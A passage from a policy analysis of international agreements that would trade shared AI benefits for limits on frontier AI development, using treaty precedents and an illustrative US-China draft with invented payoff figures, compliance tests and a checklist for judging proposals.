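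The treaty now also limits HFCs, greenhouse gases that replaced many of the original chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries, less than $2 million each on average. Future costs are higher, with an expert panel estimating a need of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported in November that members had approved $695 million, which, if correct, is well below even the lower estimate.

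Barrett credits the trade restrictions with deterring free-riders, but explains that ozone was an unusually easy case because the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to persuade poorer countries to join and stop production from moving to non-members. No leading AI power has shown that it would give up frontier development alone, so the penalties and payments in an AI agreement would need to achieve much more.

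### Climate clubs and the limits of tariffs

Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty for countries that stay out of a climate club. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his example, the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion by joining, because it would avoid paying the tariff and would collect it from the remaining outsiders.

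In a model of 15 regions, no region joined without a tariff. The tariff needed for success depended on how much the club demanded:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff needed to get all or nearly all the possible gains |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | 3% |
| $50 | 5% |
| $100 | Around 10% or more |

With a target carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower than with a $50 target, because most countries chose to pay the tariff rather than join. A club that sets its target too high can therefore achieve less than one with a target half as high.

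The penalty also has to depend on membership. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) calculate that border taxes based on the carbon in each product would achieve only 3.4% of the ideal cut in emissions, while a climate club would achieve 33% to 68%, depending on whether the European Union founded it alone or with other large economies. By analogy, a tax on AI services from outside countries would probably do much less than a penalty on all their trade.

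Tariffs still look far too weak to bring a leading AI power into an agreement. In Nordhaus's example, the tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stays out, about 0.1% of its national income in 2011. A government that expected transformative AI to bring a lasting military advantage would readily accept that loss. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but when the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025, China retaliated with tariffs of 125%.

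It is also uncertain whether the tariffs would be legal. Nordhaus would amend trade law to permit them and forbid retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) argues that a World Trade Organization panel would uphold a well-designed club, but acknowledges that clubs raise "unsettled questions".

Restricting trade in AI goods would hurt states outside an agreement more than a general tariff would. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international organisation that would certify states' AI rules, on condition that those states restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. This could work well against a country that wants to build data centres but has no chip industry. It would work less well against China, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. Threatening China with restrictions it already faces can't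 deter it from staying out, though offering to lift them might persuade it to join.

### What happened when the United States stayed out

The United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but never ratified it. Every other UN member state has joined. Such wide membership is weak evidence of how much the convention requires of its members. A study for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, modelled rich countries' payments to poorer ones for conservation. In one example, full cooperation among 20 rich countries would add 182 units of benefit, but at most three countries could sustain cooperation. In another, 71 countries could sustain cooperation, but full cooperation among 20 would add only 0.02 units.

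The United States has stayed outside the convention but has still been a major contributor to the Global Environment Facility, which pays for projects under the convention. Its absence has therefore cost the convention less in public money than in company payments. Member governments can at least urge their companies to pay into the Cali Fund. The American government has not committed to doing so, and many of the world's largest drug and technology companies are American.

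American companies still have some obligations. A company that collects a plant in Kenya needs a Kenyan permit and must keep its contract, because Kenyan law applies there. If it does its research in the European Union, it is also subject to European checks. If it takes the plant home, there is no American checkpoint to verify where the plant came from. The United States did join the plant treaty, in 2017, which gives American breeders access to seeds under a standard contract. A country may thus refuse a broad set of principles but accept an agreement that supplies something its companies want.

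The United States, which had been the WHO's largest contributor, left in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%. An AI fund that depended on American money could lose it in the same way, and an upfront deposit would protect the fund better than annual contributions.

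The WHO's flu contracts are less vulnerable to a country's withdrawal because the WHO signed them with companies. A manufacturer still owes its promised share of vaccine after its home country leaves the WHO. But the American government never promised to allow vaccine exports, and now that it has left the WHO, it has no membership to lose by blocking them.

Other countries could collect some money from American AI developers without the US government's consent. The European Union already bars AI systems that break its rules from its market, and it could make a benefit-sharing contract another condition of entry. But it has no power to stop a training run in Texas, and only the government of the country where a company trains its models can reliably make that company slow down.

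### Who has to be inside

An agreement can slow the frontier only if it covers the actors who could keep it moving.

| Actor | Effect if it stays outside | What might bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | The other is likely to keep racing | The other's restraint, with a believable share of the gains |
| A leading AI company | It can overtake those that slow down | A law in its home country |
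| Suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Outsiders can buy what they need to catch up | Secure access to AI and compensation for lost sales |
| States with large data centres | Developers can move their training there | Chips supplied only on condition of restraint |
| Other states | Little immediate effect on speed | Money, infrastructure and a say in the rules |

The United States and China matter most because they control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. In Barrett's model, two identical states can always sustain full cooperation, but the gap between these two may still make one of them refuse to cooperate.

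Governments cannot leave companies to decide for themselves whether to accept limits, because even one company that refuses could lead the others to abandon them. If both governments imposed the same limits by law, each company would know that its competitors had to obey them too.

States that supply chips but have no frontier developers could join through a narrower agreement that controls their exports without limiting their research. More states will probably need to join over time, because better algorithms let a country do more with fewer chips. An agreement that requires two members today may require ten in a few years.

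### A small agreement or a universal one

A universal agreement would have wider support and leave developers fewer places to move to. But every additional state has to consent, and negotiators often get that consent by asking for less. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, wondered whether 195 states had agreed in Paris because the agreement required very little of them. In other work, Barrett showed that a treaty that is "broad but shallow" can do more good than one that is "narrow but deep". A broad but shallow treaty may well be better for incident reporting, which requires little of each country and works better with more countries, but it is unlikely to be better for limits on frontier training, since small limits in 190 countries would barely affect the two that matter.

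The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 shows that an agreement among a few states can work. The United States and Russia owned islands where the seals bred, while Japanese and Canadian hunters killed them at sea and were wiping out the herds. Japan, and Britain on Canada's behalf, agreed to stop the hunting at sea. In return, Japan and Canada each received 15% of the skins that the Americans and Russians took on land. Members also refused to import skins from seals that anyone else killed at sea. The herds recovered, and FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* counts the treaty as a success. It ended when Japan withdrew in 1941. The governments could count the skins, which made them much easier to divide than the gains from AI.

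States left out of a small AI agreement could object that two governments were deciding how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop and who should profit from it. The excluded states would bear part of the risk without having agreed to the terms. They could also suspect the two governments of protecting their own companies, since a rule that keeps dangerous chips from other countries also shuts out competitors.

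The leaders could reply that slowing their own developers makes other countries safer without requiring anything from them. In the payoff table, outsiders do better than members. Waiting for every country to agree could leave them all exposed to the race for years, and the United States and China can be more careful without Brazil's permission.

That reply is convincing if the leaders restrain only themselves, but not if they also deny chips or models to countries that had no part in the decision. Those countries are giving something up, so they deserve a share of the benefits and a vote on the rules that bind them. Negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to make a similar concession when non-nuclear states demanded access to civilian nuclear technology.

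*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that an environmental agreement whose members cooperate only partially can start small and grow large over time. An AI agreement could allow for such growth by publishing its entry terms from the beginning. A country could then see what it would receive and have to give up, and the founders could not demand more from it once it became a serious competitor.

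## Putting a draft agreement to the tests

Researchers have proposed several agreements that would share AI's benefits in return for limits on its development. The proposals describe the limits in some detail but mostly leave open how much would be shared. Combining parts of them into one short draft with numbers gives an idea of whether the United States and China would keep such a deal and what could break it.

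### Five existing proposals

The mildest proposal offers access to AI in return for regulation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to member countries, much as Gavi does with vaccines. To join, a country might have to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Ho and colleagues also hope that if a neutral group had its own advanced AI, falling behind in a race would be less dangerous for either side. But systems powerful enough to have that effect would probably be general-purpose, so the Collaborative could also spread dangerous abilities.

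*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats allies and rivals differently. The United States might give Taiwan more military protection to secure its supply of chips. It might give China narrow defensive AI in return for a promise to stop certain dangerous projects and not to steal American model weights. The aim is to protect the American lead to allow time for safety work. China would in effect be accepting second place, which it is unlikely to do for defensive tools alone.

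Two other proposals would stop frontier development almost everywhere. Under Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), only one secure international laboratory could develop advanced AI. Its members would share the results, starting with scientific and medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on. With a single developer there would be no race, but the leading states would first have to close their own projects, and the proposal does not address whether they would agree. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep national AI industries but ban large training runs. The main benefit for members is permission to keep using AI chips under supervision, which they would deny to non-members.

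The most recent proposal is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China ban runaway AI-driven research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that developers would have to publish their training methods. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, but the deal would preserve some of its lead in computing power. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario.

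| Proposal | Who gives | Who receives | What they receive | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states, aid programmes and AI companies | Member countries, especially poorer ones | Safe advanced AI, training and infrastructure | Looser regulation or some military AI |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | The United States | Allies and rivals | Money, monitored models, defensive tools, security guarantees | Allies accept safety rules; rivals stop certain projects |
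| MAGIC | One joint laboratory | All signatories | Discoveries, and later a share of profits | All other advanced AI development |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Members | Security and supervised use of AI chips | Large training runs and some research |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Each other and other members | Published methods, AI access, data centres, a share of wealth | Runaway AI research and systems above an agreed ceiling |

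Plan A has the clearest exchange between the two rivals, because the United States would start publishing valuable methods as soon as the deal began. It could not take those methods back if China cheated. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal failed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today.

### A draft for illustration

Nobody has proposed the agreement below. Its training limit comes from Scher and colleagues, and the benefits it shares are money and access to hosted models, because the giver can withhold both.

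1. **Limit.** For three years, neither the United States nor China allows a training run larger than the largest either had completed at signature. The limit falls each year to offset better algorithms.
2. **Inspection.** Each opens every site with more than 16 leading AI chips to the other's inspectors.
3. **Exchange.** Each pays the other a third of its frontier developers' profits and gives it access to models that both have tested. The models stay on the provider's computers.
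4. **Levy.** Each pays 1% of the same profits into a fund that buys AI access and infrastructure for other members.
5. **Disputes.** A new training method stays off limits until both sides approve it.
6. **Breach.** A side that refuses or fails an inspection loses its payments and access after 30 days, and the other side may resume development.

The limit has to fall because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability drops by two-thirds every year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years, a fixed limit would allow models as capable as those that would have needed 27 times as much computing power at the start. Cutting the limit by two-thirds a year would cancel this out, though the drop may be faster now that AI does much of the research.

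The rule on disputes answers an objection to Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains how each side could destroy the other's data centres but not how they would try to settle a disagreement first. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn on the job, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. One of Plan A's creators replied that even this would be better than having no deal. That may be true, but a government would want to know the procedure before exposing its economy to a rival. Banning new methods by default is crude, and either side could use it to block something harmless, but both would know in advance how a dispute would be handled.

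The term is short because long agreements often fail. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's creators saw about a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance over three years would be about 18%.

### The assumptions

The test uses these invented figures:

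- American developers earn $400 billion a year in profits and Chinese developers $100 billion, or $500 billion in total.
- Winning an uncontrolled race is worth $750 billion a year, made up of all the profits and $250 billion worth of power that the winner cannot share.
- Such a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero.
- The extra safety under the agreement is worth $250 billion a year to each side.
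- If both raced from today, the United States would have a 60% chance of winning and China 40%. Each month that a breach stays hidden adds five percentage points to the cheater's chance.
- Inspectors take three months to find a breach.

The profit figure is for a possible future year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so developers may have little profit to share for some time. Until they do, access to models would have to be the main benefit. The calculation excludes that access because its value is so uncertain.

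### Is the share large enough?

A third of $500 billion is about $167 billion. American developers would pay China $133 billion and Chinese developers would pay the United States $33 billion, a net transfer of $100 billion a year to China. The gap between the two countries' AI profits would shrink from $300 billion to $100 billion.

This payment would not stop a race by itself. In Bova and colleagues' example, the chance of a safe outcome is 25% without sharing, and the payment would raise it only to 37%, because a third of the profits is less than a quarter of everything the winner gains. Full safety would require a payment of about $313 billion, or 63% of the profits.

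Under the draft, inspectors also enforce a limit, so the payment only has to make complying worth more than cheating. The figures below, in billions of dollars a year, apply Aarne and Petrie's compliance test.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit, with no sharing | 650 | 350 |
| Keeps the agreement as drafted | 546 | 449 |
| Cheats | 506 | 371 |
| Both race from the start | 405 | 270 |

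Without sharing, China would do better by cheating, but sharing a third makes complying the better choice for both sides. On these assumptions, any share between about 8% and 46% would work. A third is not the best choice, because it leaves China a margin of $78 billion over cheating but the United States only $40 billion. At 27%, each would have a margin of $59 billion.

### Would both sides sign?

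Both sides would do better under the deal than in an open race, if they agree on the odds of winning. If the United States thought its chance of winning was 75%, it would expect to gain more from cheating than from keeping the deal, even if that estimate was wrong.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably believe time is on their side, and that they will want a deal only once they take the danger seriously or realise they are not catching up. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely to want one, because the country in the lead tends to think things are going fine. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives reasons to doubt that China will ever see itself as losing, since it leads in power plants, batteries and industrial robots, and an American lead of about eight months in AI might not be decisive.

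American politics may be the larger obstacle. Congress would see $133 billion a year going to China but would not see the disaster that the agreement prevented. Starting at 10% would cut the net transfer to $30 billion and still satisfy the test, though China would have almost no margin. Hosted models and jointly funded medical research could make up some of the difference.

### Could either side hide a breach?

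Hidden chips are probably not the main danger at first. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A side that secretly misused its large, declared data centres could move much faster, and the danger grows with the number of chips. Under Plan A, computing power increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's estimates, Forethought calculates that a burst of AI-driven research would run 25 times as fast in 2033 as at the start of the deal, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A burst that took a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who need three months would arrive long after it was over. The draft should therefore limit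 new chips as well as training runs, which is close to Forethought's preferred alternative.

Finding a breach also does not guarantee a response. If China cheated, the United States would stop its payments and save $100 billion a year. If the United States cheated, China could withhold only $33 billion and would probably lose the $133 billion it was receiving, so it might overlook the breach. The United States should therefore put a year's payment in escrow, for China to keep if inspectors find an American breach.

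Plan A's penalty is harsher but has a similar weakness. Each side builds its new data centres where the other can destroy or disable them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a state would do this to punish cheating, because the cheater would do the same in return. If both lost their new data centres, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth.

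### What would other countries gain?

The 1% levy would raise $5 billion a year, about 30 times the average budget of the Montreal Protocol's fund. That would pay for about 21 million ChatGPT subscriptions at the 2025 price of $20 a month. Most countries with no frontier developer should want to join, because they would give up very little and could receive something useful.

A group of richer countries that hoped to build its own frontier AI would have to give up much more. A share of $5 billion would hardly compensate the European Union for abandoning that hope, so it might prefer to stay out and free-ride on the others' restraint.

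### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others unchanged. The figures show what each side gets from complying and from cheating, in billions of dollars a year.

| Change | United States: complies / cheats | China: complies / cheats | Result | Could a different share save the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 546 / 506 | 449 / 371 | Both comply | Not needed |
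| Wider gap: the US chance of winning is 75% | 546 / 608 | 449 / 270 | The United States cheats | Yes, at 12% or less |
| Slower detection: six months | 546 / 608 | 449 / 473 | Both cheat | No |
| A major bloc outside has a 15% chance of winning first | 464 / 506 | 382 / 371 | The United States cheats | No |

The draft stops working if the American lead grows until the United States has more than about a 66% chance of winning the race. The United States would then be paying for restraint from a rival it no longer feared. Negotiators could rescue the deal by cutting China's share, and China would have reason to accept because its own prospects in a race would be worse. Early signs of a growing lead would include a widening gap on private tests and American developers moving computing power from serving customers to research and training. Kokotajlo thinks research and training may already use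 about half of those developers' computing power.

Slower detection does more damage. The United States would start to gain from cheating if a breach could stay hidden for 4.2 months. Beyond 4.7 months, the two sides together would expect more from cheating than the whole agreement is worth, so no way of dividing the money would help. Before signing, governments could test for this problem with drills in which each side hides a harmless training run and times how long the other's inspectors take to find it. They should also count the chips that neither side can locate. Kokotajlo warns that because of smuggling, even China may not know where all of its chips are, so it might be unable to prove its good faith.

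If the major state outside the agreement were China or the United States, there would be no deal to test. In the last row, the outsider is instead a group of European and other middle powers whose victory would wipe out both members' gains. The row assumes that a member that cheated could still outrun the group. The United States would leave once it thought the group had more than about a 7% chance of winning, and at 12% no division of the money would keep both members in the deal.

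That is a low threshold, and such a group is possible. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) finds that these countries could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would take far more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest competitor to catch up about two years into a US-China pause, which is less than the draft's three-year term. Early signs would be large chip orders by the group and well-known researchers returning home to join a shared project. The two leaders would need to offer these countries much more than the levy, such as secure access to the best models and a vote on the rules.

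Although the thresholds come from invented figures, the difference between the cases probably holds more widely. Negotiators can adjust the price when the gap between the two sides changes, but doing so cannot make up for slow inspections or a capable competitor outside the deal.

### A checklist for judging a real proposal

1. **Does anyone promise to slow down?** A programme can meet GovAI's broad definition of benefit sharing without asking for any restraint.
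2. **Does the limit bind the leader?** If only followers hold back, there will be fewer racers but the frontier may move almost as fast.
3. **How much of the whole prize does the loser get?** Count military and political power as well as profits, and count only what reaches the rival or a cause it values.
4. **Does the text name the sum, who pays it and when?** If it leaves these to a later annex, assume that the parties have not agreed on them.
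5. **Would each side sign if it privately expected to win?** Use each government's own view of its chances, which may add up to more than 100%.
6. **Could the benefits help a rival build its next frontier model?** If so, check whether the giver can withdraw them.
7. **Would inspectors find a breach before it paid off?** Ask for the results of drills, and ask again as the number of chips grows.
8. **Who loses when the benefits stop?** A penalty that hurts the wronged side more than the cheater is unlikely to deter anyone.
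9. **What happens when members disagree about a new technique?** There should be a default rule that applies until they settle the matter.
10. **Who outside could reach the frontier first?** The offer to that state should match what it would give up by joining.
11. **How much has the follower received before the technology becomes decisive?** It should not rely on anything due later unless it could still respond to a refusal.
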